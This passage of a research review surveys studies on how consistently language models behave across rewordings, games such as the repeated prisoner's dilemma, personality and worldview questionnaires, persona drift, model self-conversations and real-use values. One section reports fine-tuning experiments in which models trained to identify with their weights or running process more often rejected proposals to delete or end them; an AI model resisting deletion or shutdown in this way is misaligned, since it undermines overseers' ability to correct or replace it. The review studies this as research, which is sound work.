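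Newer models can be much less sensitive to rewording. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) play games in which they had to infer something hidden, such as how often an opponent chooses each of two actions. The models' stated estimates were about as accurate when the actions were labelled Z and Y as when they were labelled A and B. In a poker game, replacing the numbers on the cards with letters or reordering the parts of the prompt made little difference to estimates of an opponent's card. Changing the story had a larger effect. When the first game was presented as a story about a chief executive choosing business strategies, the smaller models got substantially worse at inferring the opponent's strategy. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant wording used up some of their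 capacity. They tested only a handful of variants, whereas Sclar and colleagues searched for the widest gap, so comparing the two results may exaggerate how much models have improved.

### Opinions and worldviews

Opinions are a better test of shared structure than accuracy, since many have no correct answer that would keep separate mechanisms in line.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave two surveys from human psychology to eight models from six developers, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.3. The first, the Primals Inventory, asks for ratings of 18 statements about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The second has 42 forced-choice questions covering 119 positions on subjects such as human nature, authority and the source of morality. Each model took each survey ten times without a system prompt (the instructions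 that precede a conversation), and its answers varied little between runs, especially on the first survey. The models answered each question in isolation, so this consistency could not have come from seeing their earlier answers.

The researchers then put a one-sentence prompt before the questions. "You are an AI agent" and "You are a philosopher" left all four primal scores unchanged, while prompts describing an ordinary tax accountant and one who helps clients evade taxes moved them slightly. The worldview survey was more sensitive. The AI agent and philosopher prompts shifted the fewest positions, the ordinary accountant prompt shifted more, and the tax evasion prompt shifted the most. The shifts also had recognisable themes. For example, the philosopher prompt moved answers towards a spiritual account of reality, and both tax prompts moved them towards a human-centred view of nature.

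A longer prompt of 171 words described an outlook, rather than a role, based on mindfulness and care for others. It moved more than half of the 119 positions and raised the scores for a safe world and a living world by 0.58 and 0.63 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*).

Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that primal beliefs behave more like stable dispositions, while answers to the worldview survey depend more on the role a model has adopted. However, the two surveys differ in format. Each primal score is the average of 5 to 15 ratings, so small movements in opposite directions cancel out. The worldview survey uses forced choices, and a choice can flip if the options were almost equally likely. Asking both sets of questions in both formats would separate these explanations.

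A model prompted to play a tax evader can be expected to answer differently, so the shift in its answers fits a semi-stable structure whose role varies with the persona, rather than a failure of consistency. The ten repetitions rule out large random variation, but they use the same questions each time, so they don't test the effect of rewording. Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers depend on how the survey items are worded.

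### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

For strategies, the usual test is a game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The most common payoffs in these experiments are as follows, with the row player's points first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. If the game continues for many rounds, a player can reward cooperation and punish defection, which makes cooperation worthwhile. One strategy, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

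In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which language models played against one another and against fixed strategies such as tit for tat. Each match had a known probability of ending after every round. The models made almost 32,000 moves and gave a short reason for each.

To describe a player's style, Payne and Alloui-Cros compute a *strategic fingerprint*, which consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Writing the player's own move first, CD means that the player cooperated and the opponent defected. Then

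P(C | CD) = times the player cooperated right after CD ÷ times CD occurred with a round to follow

and the other three work the same way. Suppose a match goes like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | C |
| Opponent | C | D | D | C | D | C | C | C |

The player cooperates and the opponent defects in rounds 2 and 5. The player then defects in round 3 but cooperates in round 6, so P(C | CD) is 1/2. After mutual cooperation in rounds 1, 4 and 6, the player cooperates twice and defects once, so P(C | CC) is 2/3. The remaining two probabilities are both 1, each based on a single case.

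In the last tournament, three language models played one another, a random player and a program that infers its opponent's strategy. The language models had these fingerprints:

| Model | After CC | After CD (exploited) | After DC (exploited the other) | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 |
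| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 |

Claude, GPT-4o mini and Gemini almost always continued mutual cooperation, so their styles differed only after someone had defected. After being exploited, Claude cooperated again about five times in eight, GPT-4o mini a little less than half the time, and Gemini about one time in eleven. The prompts were identical, so the differences must come from the models or from the histories their own play produced.

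Those histories affect the measured probabilities. An earlier tournament had the same 10 per cent chance of a match ending after each round, but the models played mostly against fixed strategies. There, the probability of cooperating after being exploited was 0.155 for GPT-4o mini and 0.034 for Gemini. Both figures roughly tripled in the later tournament, though GPT-4o mini remained the more forgiving. One likely reason for the increase is that a fingerprint records only the previous round. An opponent's defection after ten rounds of cooperation and its tenth defection in a row both count as CD, although a sensible player might respond to them differently. The ranking of the models is therefore better evidence of a lasting style than the exact probabilities.

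A model's fingerprint can also change while its strategy stays the same. When the chance of the match ending rose to 75 per cent, Gemini's overall cooperation rate fell from 85.2 to 2.2 per cent. A single rule, "cooperate only if the match is likely to continue", would produce both figures. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 87.6 to 95.7 per cent, even though cooperation had become less rewarding. GPT-4o mini's probability of cooperating after exploitation in that tournament, 0.167, comes from only six decisions.

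Payne and Alloui-Cros argue from the models' stated reasons that the models take the length of the match into account. In a sample from the tournament with a 25 per cent chance of ending, Gemini cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time when its reason mentioned the length of the match and 81.6 per cent when it didn't. This is a correlation, and an opponent's hostile play could have prompted both the defection and the mention of length. All seven tournaments used one standard prompt, so they test whether a style persists under new conditions but not whether it survives rewording.

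### The same game in other words

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, did vary the wording. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 matches in each condition. Their prompt described a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and adapts to gain an advantage. This description came as two sentences of prose, a bulleted list or a table. In separate comparisons, the researchers changed how the prompt described the game (in standard terms, in moral language or in terms of risk) and how it presented earlier rounds. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points:

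| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Record of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of their moves when the persona was written in prose, but in only 23.0 per cent when it was written as bullet points. At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with one stable structure for "strategic player" that both versions activate.

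But the 75-point gap overstates the effect on a single decision. When GPT-5.2 played against four fixed strategies instead of its copy, the same change of layout altered cooperation by 27.1 points on average. Two copies respond to each other, so one early defection can start a long run of retaliation. Claude and Gemini were also more sensitive to layout when playing their copies, while DeepSeek was less sensitive. The two personas also differ slightly in wording. In the prose version, the model is told to seek an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the list has a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive". Some of the effect may come from that emphasis.

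Ye and colleagues found a more selective effect in a simulated social network of 100 agents. When they changed GPT-5.2's personas from bullet points to prose, the agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, in 99.7 per cent of matched cases, but the same target in only 55.1 per cent. The share of their interactions directed at agents from other opinion groups rose by 5.15 percentage points.

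It matters whether a change of wording ought to affect behaviour. Bullets carry no information about an opponent, but a story about friends might. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, examine the second kind of change. They call a model *strategically robust* if it chooses each action equally often in every story that leaves the payoffs unchanged. For two stories, a business meeting *b* and a conversation between friends *s*, the score is

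R = 1 − D(b, s) / log 2

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *R* is 1 if the choices are equally frequent in both stories, and 0 if they never overlap.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read their cooperation rates from charts published by Lorè and Heydari in 2024 rather than running models themselves. Lorè and Heydari had tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 with 300 trials per story and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in none of the business trials and in 98.7 per cent of the trials between friends, which gives an *R* of about 0.05. In a game where cooperation is best whatever the other player does, GPT-4 always cooperated in both stories, so *R* is 1. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report an average *R* of 0.783 across models and games, but they deliberately reduced every effect by 30 per cent to make the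 estimate cautious. Without the reduction, the average would be about 0.69.

A high *R* is not always a good sign. GPT-3.5 scores highest of the three models because it rarely cooperates in either story, and a model that ignored the game altogether would score 1.

GPT-4's behaviour could come from two consistent strategies, one for business and one for friendship, with the story determining which one it uses. It could equally come from a single representation of how people treat one another that takes their relationship into account. Either would be a stable structure, but neither would produce consistent play across stories. Game descriptions had smaller effects in the study by Ye and colleagues, but this doesn't show that newer models have overcome the sensitivity, because none of those descriptions changed the relationship between the players as clearly.

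Adding numbers to a game can have a similar effect to adding a story. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) compares realistic scenarios with and without explicit payoffs in 14 models. In the prisoner's dilemma and the related game of Chicken, adding payoffs made models 7.7 percentage points more likely to choose a Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player gains by changing course alone. It also made them 10.6 points less likely to choose what was best for the players as a group. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs but no story, models chose the equilibrium about 91 per cent of the time. This may be because a bare payoff table looks like a textbook exercise, where the equilibrium is the standard answer.

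A stricter rewording expresses the same fact in opposite terms. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers replaced a statement of how similar the other player was to the model with one of how different it was, so "80 per cent similar" became "20 per cent different". Gemini and GPT models behaved much as before and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, but Gemma stopped cooperating unless the stated difference was zero. The Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek results are what one would expect if both wordings led to the same representation of similarity. Gemma may lack such a representation, or the word "different" may discourage cooperation regardless of the number.

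It can also be unclear why a model doesn't respond to a change in wording. *SODE* (2026) added a reminder to think about the long term, without changing the game's rules or payoffs. A reasoning model then cooperated more steadily with a generous opponent. An instruction-tuned model hardly changed, which might mean that it had a firm strategy or that the reminder was irrelevant to how it chose its moves.

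### Switching from round to round

A strategy should also stay consistent within a match. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, measured how often players changed their action from one round to the next. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in four games, each framed with six stories. For each of the 96 combinations, 100 pairs played ten rounds without communicating, and another 100 pairs exchanged one-sentence messages before every move. The messages were *cheap talk*, meaning that they did not directly affect payoffs or commit players to any action.

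On average, players switched 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. Messages reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations, increased it in 5 and made no clear difference in the other 20. All five increases occurred in stories about social life or teams. Two models account for most of the average effect. Switching fell by 83.2 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B and 73.5 in Granite 3.3 8B, but by only 14.5 in Gemma 2 9B and 8.3 in Falcon 3 7B.

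Without messages, players switched actions too often to be choosing at random. A player who independently chooses the first action with probability *p* in every round switches with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. Qwen switched 94.4 per cent of the time, and 91.5 per cent of its players switched at every opportunity. It did so even in Harmony, the game in which cooperation is always best. In most of the perfectly alternating pairs there, both players cooperated in one round and both defected in the next, a pattern that two tit-for-tat players could not produce from any starting point.

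The apparently unstable strategy is therefore a very regular habit. It recurs across games and stories, so it would pass a simple test of recurrence, but it has little to do with each game's incentives. Lorè and colleagues point out that a tendency to avoid repeating the last action would fit the data. Researchers would have to change how the prompt presents previous rounds to check this.

The study also separates two reasons for switching. Let *p* be the probability that the model assigns to cooperating in one round and *q* the probability in the next. If the model draws both moves at random from these probabilities, the chance that they differ is

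(q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how much the model's probability of choosing a given move drifted between rounds, and the other two measure how undecided it was in each round. If the probability moves from 0.9 to 0.1, the expected switching rate is 0.82, of which 0.64 is drift. If it stays at 0.5, the rate is 0.50, all from indecision. Transcripts alone cannot separate these cases reliably, so Lorè and colleagues used the probabilities that the models assigned to each move.

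Researchers replayed recorded matches and changed only the latest message. In Qwen, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.94 percentage points compared with no message, 4.22 through less drift and 8.72 through less indecision. Unrelated text lowered it by 7.39 points, but raised it by 8.19 if the prompt presented that text as coming from the partner. Both the message's content and its apparent author therefore affect switching. In Granite, the latest message had almost no immediate effect, so Granite's steadier play probably depended on what had accumulated over earlier rounds.

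Lorè and colleagues also recorded activations after messages about mutual benefit and messages about self-interest, and derived a direction that separates the two. They then removed this direction from the residual stream whenever the model chose a move in the prisoner's dilemma. At layer 22 of Qwen, switching rose from 6.0 to 70.0 per cent. Falcon showed a similar effect in its late layers. This is evidence that the models use the direction when choosing a move, but the researchers did not repeat the removal with random directions, so it is uncertain whether the effect is specific to this one.

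### What outputs leave open

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most discussed games in the social sciences, so a model that plays it consistently could have learned separate responses from its training text that happen to agree. Payne and Alloui-Cros tried to limit the use of memorised answers by varying the length of matches and including opponents that do not appear in the older literature. These changes make it less likely that a model is reciting a whole match, but it could still use the same stock response to being exploited in every match.

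In the worldview surveys, all eight models gave the same answers on around half of the positions, although they are separate networks from six developers. Similar training text and post-training are enough to explain that agreement. Post-training seems to matter for some of it, since the base version of Llama 3.1 70B described the world more favourably than its post-trained counterpart. Similar training could likewise make different mechanisms within one network produce the same answers.

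Some inconsistent behaviour could occur because a model makes too little use of a structure it already has. Sobotka and colleagues looked for this in games against an opponent with a fixed but hidden strategy. They trained probes to read that strategy from a model's activations just before it chose a move. Always making the best reply to the decoded strategy would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, this approach would have achieved 96.2 per cent of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent.

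The models' estimates of their opponent's strategy had only a weak effect on their moves. When the researchers steered activations towards a different opponent strategy, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Llama also favoured the option labelled A. It often gave the best move a probability above 0.9 when that move was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. The preference stayed with the letter when the researchers changed the order of the options. Relabelling the options could therefore change how Llama acted on its estimates of its opponent, even though it hardly affected the estimates themselves.

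These findings fit weak recruitment, but what the probe decodes about the opponent's strategy may be little more than a tally of past moves. A simple predictor given only the payoffs and past moves listed in the prompt estimated that strategy almost as well as the probe did. However, the predictor did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium, which the probe could decode from Llama's activations, so the model had computed at least the equilibrium.

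The gap between estimates and moves is narrower in stronger models. GPT-5.4 mini would have gained by making the best reply to its own stated estimate in only 8.5 per cent of two-action games, but in 28.1 per cent of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they answer, mostly lacked the preference for a particular letter. Claude's reasoning included explicit estimates of the opponent's strategy, so some of its consistency may come from having an estimate already written down when it chooses a move.

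## Behaviour in a persona: questionnaires, long conversations and real use

Unlike a strategy for a game, which governs one kind of decision, a persona should affect almost everything a model writes. Researchers usually measure personas with questionnaires designed for people. The model rates how well statements such as "Is depressed, blue" describe it, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and its score for a trait is the average of its ratings for the relevant statements.

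For *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than two million answers of this kind from 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. Their test framework, PERSIST, uses 71 statements about the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and three darker ones, such as narcissism. A model rates the statements one at a time, with its earlier answers still in the conversation, and repeats the questionnaire in 250 random orders. In most experiments the sampling temperature was 0, so the model always picked its most probable next token.

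Larger models gave steadier ratings, but the standard deviation of a rating across the 250 orders stayed above 0.3 even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. If a model rates a statement 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the other 10%, the standard deviation for that statement is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. An average of 0.3 over many statements could also come from a few ratings that jump by two points while most never change.

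At temperature 0, the order of the statements can matter only because the model's earlier answers remain in its context. The experiment therefore measures how much those answers influence the next one. The results are compatible with the worldview surveys described earlier, in which models answered each question in isolation and varied little between runs. They still count against a stable persona, because a model with a stable persona should describe itself the same way whatever the order of the questions.

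Tosato and colleagues also wrote 100 paraphrases of each statement. Paraphrasing caused significantly more variation than reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in the 19 smaller ones. The ratings varied as much as before when the researchers replaced human-centred statements with ones suited to a language model, such as "Focuses on negative aspects" instead of "Is depressed, blue". A prompt to be a Buddhist monk made ratings steadier than the ordinary assistant's, and a prompt describing schizophrenia made them less steady.

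Ratings varied more when the models reasoned in writing before answering, although most models became more confident in each answer. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification each time and then answers in line with it. These runs used a temperature of 0.6, so a model that reasoned at length also made many more random choices before giving its rating.

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *CAPE* that keeping earlier answers in the conversation usually made seven older models more consistent. When they rearranged the answer options, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same rating in all three runs for 11.7 per cent of statements without a history and 59.2 per cent with one. But the history also changed the personality profile. In PERSIST, a history made the four largest models more consistent and the smaller ones much less consistent. The results may differ partly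 because Sandhan and colleagues kept the questions in one order, which gave each run similar earlier answers to imitate. Consistency that comes from imitating the transcript is evidence of a pattern built from the text, and gives little evidence about a persona stored in the weights.

Tosato and colleagues' results are too limited to support their conclusion that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. They compared models with people on average scores, but not on the effect of reordering the questions. Questionnaires also record how a model describes itself rather than how it behaves.

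### Between personas, within a persona and over time

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) at first seems to show the opposite. Seven models played people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, with each persona description phrased in three ways. The models described a working day and then filled in a symptom scale from 0 to 36. Across 3,473 conversations, the assigned persona accounted for 92.3 per cent of the variance in these self-reports. Three of the seven models also rated the descriptions of the working day without seeing the persona prompt, and the persona accounted for 89.5 per cent of the variance in those ratings.

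These percentages answer a different question from the one PERSIST asks. Suppose that two personas average 5 and 29 on the scale, that scores for the same persona have a standard deviation of 4, and that every score falls by 4 points between the start and end of a conversation. The variance between personas is 12² = 144, the variance within a persona is 4² = 16, and the drift adds 2² = 4. If the personas instead average 15 and 19, the last two figures stay the same, but the shares change completely:

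| Source of variance | Averages of 5 and 29 | Averages of 15 and 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Between personas | 144 (88%) | 4 (17%) |
| Within a persona | 16 (10%) | 16 (67%) |
| Drift over the conversation | 4 (2%) | 4 (17%) |

The model is equally inconsistent in both columns. A large share for the persona shows that the model can distinguish the assigned personas, which is easy when they are extreme.

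The findings of the two studies conflict much less than their titles do, because the spread within a persona is similar in both. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.5 points for the low persona, 2.6 for the high one and 4.0 for the moderate one, or between 4 and 11 per cent of the scale. In PERSIST, 0.3 points is 7.5 per cent of its 1-to-5 scale. The comparison is rough, because Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues use total scores pooled over several models, while the PERSIST figure is for single statements.

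The small share for phrasing, 0.5 per cent, is also misleading, because the statistical model gives each phrasing a single effect across all personas, so effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. For the moderate persona, a description in words produced an average self-report of 21.1, while a description in numerical ratings that was meant to be equivalent produced 15.1. For the high persona, the numerical version scored slightly higher than the verbal one, at 30.1 compared with 28.2.

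In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) applied a similar design to five published case histories. The persona's share of the variance fell to 14 per cent, while the choice of model accounted for 49 per cent. The patients' real scores ranged from 2.64 to 5.25 on a scale from 0 to 6, but the models' averages for the same five people all lay between 4.9 and 5.5. Because the simulated patients' scores differed so little, other sources accounted for most of the variance, as in the right-hand column of the table.

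The simulated patients nevertheless answered very consistently. For five of the six models, the standard deviation was only 2 to 4 per cent of the average score, and 30 per cent of the questionnaire items received exactly the same rating in all 50 runs of a condition. The models gave nearly every patient the maximum for body dissatisfaction, and only their answers about restricting food followed the case histories. A bare diagnosis with age, weight and symptom frequencies produced almost the same scores as a full life story. This would be expected if the diagnosis alone activates a stereotype stored in the weights, although scores so close to the top of the scale could also hide differences between patients. A healthy persona scored close to zero, so the models were not simply agreeing with every item.

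### Drift and changes of circumstance

Both teams also followed personas through a conversation with a neutral partner who asked simple questions. The simulated patients' self-reports rose by 0.08 to 0.22 points out of 6 over nine exchanges in four of five models, moving further from the real scores. In the ADHD study, self-reports changed by at most 0.2 points out of 36 between turns 6 and 18, but the raters' scores for the high persona fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The fall was 5.5 points when GPT 5.1 played the persona and 1.6 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Turn number accounted for only 1.3 per cent of the variance in the raters' scores.

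A model that fills in a questionnaire still has the persona description in its prompt and can answer from that, so steady self-reports do not show that the persona is still shaping its replies. But Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues mention that the ratings may also have fallen because the conversation moved to topics with fewer occasions to show symptoms, or because the raters judged long transcripts differently. The raters also agreed less with one another as the transcripts grew longer.

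Self-reports can differ greatly from behaviour even at the start. With no persona, the models reported an average ADHD symptom score of 14.7, not far below the moderate persona's 18.5, while the raters gave them only 2.2.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, changed the persona's circumstances instead. Under neutral conditions, four models and two agent frameworks (software that lets a model carry out tasks in several steps) produced almost the same Big Five profile in five trials. The researchers then told them to imagine situations such as being in a bar or having just lost a job. After an imagined divorce, GPT-4o mini's neuroticism rose by 11.6 points on a scale that goes up to 60, and its extraversion fell by 10.3. The effect sizes are uncertain, because the paper's text reports falls of more than 12 points in two of Claude Sonnet 4's traits after a divorce, while its summary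 table gives Claude an average change of 0.07, perhaps because rises and falls cancel out.

A person who had just divorced might well give different answers too, and the prompt told the models to take the event into account. Researchers can specify this variation in advance, so it fits a semi-stable persona better than question-order effects do.

One of the frameworks, AutoGen, ran on GPT-4o mini. Yu and colleagues report that its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations, while the score of the model alone typically fell by about 2. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the instructions and procedures that AutoGen adds. A persona that is stable in the model alone may therefore vary in a product built on it.

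### Stable identities that contradict themselves

A persona can be stable but inaccurate, as the simulated patients show, or stable but incoherent. An experiment from September 2026 used six descriptions of what a language model is, such as its weights, its character or the current conversation, and a contradictory version of each. In one contradictory version, the model can care about things beyond the conversation, but caring requires persistence, which the model lacks. Five models each received one description as a system prompt and then rated how much they would like to switch to various identities, including their own.

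The models gave the assigned identity the highest average rating in 36 of 48 combinations of a contradictory identity and a set of alternatives, and the second highest in the other 12. Still, every coherent description scored higher than its contradictory version, both averaged over all trials and within each of the five models. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for much of the preference for the assigned identity, since they preferred it in every combination. Claude Opus 4.6 usually identified the contradictions and sometimes explained them away, for instance as an honest reflection of uncertainty about its own nature.

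A model that tends to endorse whatever its system prompt says would show the same preference for any identity it was assigned. That preference would be stable, but it would fail the test of specificity because it would not require a structure for the particular identity. The ratings were also single judgements, so they do not show whether the identity would last through a long conversation.

The evidence would be stronger if an identity affected decisions in ways specific to it. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, fine-tuned five models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the weights, the running process or the model's goal. The training data contained no preferences or intentions. Models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject a proposal to delete those weights. Those trained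 to identify with the running process became 52 points more likely to reject ending it, but those trained to identify with their goal became only 8 points more likely to reject a proposal that threatened it. In 14 of the 20 cases where the proposal threatened something the models had not been trained to identify with, they objected less than the original models did.

These identities do well on specificity and reach, since they guided choices that did not appear in the training data. But Hao and Ho could give the same five models several incompatible identities. A model holding firmly to an identity is therefore only weak evidence that the identity describes it accurately.

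### Models left to talk to each other

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics to see where the conversations went. Some debates were between two copies of one model and others between different models. They used a separate language model to convert each reply into a vector, then subtracted the average vector for its topic, leaving mostly style and approach.

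Conversations between copies of a model started out alike and then moved towards regions characteristic of that model, even when the copies had no side to defend. Repeated runs ended in similar places. In mixed pairs, models moved towards their partner's region, some more than others. Claude Haiku drew other models towards its own habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

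To check that the regions are separate, Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and take a value above 1 as a sign of separation. That threshold is too low. If W(A) and W(B) are the spreads of the two sets of replies, then

average squared distance = W(A) + W(B) + squared distance between the centres

and dividing by W(A) always gives more than 1. Two models that ended in exactly the same region, with the same spread, would score 2. The reported scores run from 1.50 to 4.08, and half of them are below 2. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence for separate regions than these scores are.

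The best-known case is Claude Opus 4. Ko and Geiping cite an Anthropic report in which more than 90 per cent of conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to a "spiritual bliss" state of symbols and very few words. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an Anthropic researcher recalls being startled by how consistently this happened. One proposed explanation is feedback: each copy responds to the other's warmth with slightly more of its own, until a small tendency dominates the conversation. If so, the outcome would exaggerate the persona, just as playing against a copy exaggerated the effects of prompt layout in the prisoner's dilemma. Consistent with this, the science magazine Nautilus reports that models that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, usually before reaching the last stage.

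When two copies of a model talk to each other, the most common topic differs between models, though no model's conversations were all about the same topic. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, which summarises tests of seven Claude models with 200 conversations each, lists the most common topic as consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72 per cent of conversations) and Opus 4 (35 per cent), performativity for Opus 4.6 (46 per cent), and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50 per cent). A companion summary, *Section 7*, gives uncertainty as the main topic for the newer Claude Mythos Preview (50 per cent). The instructions were equally open-ended for every model, so the differences probably come from training.

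### Values in real conversations

People who use a model usually want something from it, and they steer the conversation in a way that a copy of the model does not. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started with 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers called for judgement. A Claude model then listed the values expressed in the replies, such as "clarity" or "patient wellbeing".

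The list contained 3,307 values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9 and transparency in 17.4, while three quarters of the values each occurred less than 0.04 per cent of the time. Many were typical of particular tasks, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in questions about disputed events. Transparency's frequency varied least across tasks, but its standard deviation was still 1.23 times its mean.

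The values Claude expressed also varied with the user's. Claude and the user expressed the same value in 20.1 per cent of cases when Claude supported what the user wanted, compared with 1.2 per cent when it strongly resisted. Either a persona that adapts to people or simple imitation would produce this pattern.

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, from July 2026, covers 309,815 newer conversations with three models in 20 languages. It adjusts for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, then reduces Claude's values to four axes, such as warmth versus rigour. On the axis from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 towards deference by 0.14. If positions on this axis are roughly normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one only about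 61 per cent of the time. Each model's character is therefore hard to recognise in a single conversation, although it is detectable across thousands.

The technology site The Decoder notes that the four axes capture only about 15 per cent of the variation left after the adjustments, and that Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models studied, so it may share the habits it was meant to detect.

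Data of this kind can show which values recur, and how often, when researchers have not designed the prompts, but they cannot show why. People choose which model to use and what to ask it, and statistical adjustment can account only for the differences that were labelled. Shared labels also do not imply a shared mechanism. Huang and colleagues found "patient autonomy" in medical conversations and "learner autonomy" in teaching, which could come from one concept of autonomy or from two habits learned separately.

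The differences between languages raise the same problem. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. The data included no such pair of conversations. Submitting one plan many times in both languages would show how much of the difference comes from the language and how much from the people who write in it.

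## Concepts represented alike across wordings, languages and formats

Claude's tone differs between Hindi and Russian, but researchers have to read and change its activations to find out whether it also uses different concepts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. To trace the computation, they approximated the model's MLP blocks with a large set of features, many of which each respond to one recognisable thing. They then estimated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

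In all three languages, much the same features represented smallness and the operation of finding an antonym, and together they activated features for largeness. Some language-dependent features tracked the prompt's language, and others combined this with the shared idea of largeness to produce a word in that language.

The researchers then changed one part at a time. When they suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model answered with a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt, including French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", also taken from English, the model answered with the word for "cold" in each language. Changing the language features changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

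These edits are good evidence of causal use and reach, since features taken from English worked in Chinese. They also show some specificity, because the operation, the word and the language could each change while the other two stayed the same. But they cover only one kind of question. To see how common sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had them translated, and calculated for each pair of versions

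overlap = features active in both ÷ features active in either

The overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle ones. It was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. The shared features connected more directly to English output words than to French or Chinese ones.

### Prose, code and mathematical notation

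Natural languages have a lot in common, so code and mathematical notation are a harder test. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote out 18 reasoning concepts, such as greatest common divisors and causal chains, in six forms: English, French and Chinese prose, Python code, mathematical notation and labelled steps. They used three examples of each concept, for a total of 324 texts, and ran them through five base models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

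The forms do not match perfectly. For modus ponens (inferring Q from P and "if P then Q"), the English example is about rain and wet ground, while the mathematical one is just P → Q, P ⊢ Q. The Python example is a function called *modus_ponens*, so the concept's name appears in it.

Yuan and Su recorded the activations at the last token of each text and measured the distances between them. The distances correlated more strongly with differences in form (0.43 to 0.53) than with differences in concept (0.10 to 0.20). Still, a probe trained on one form and tested on another identified the concept 33 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent by chance.

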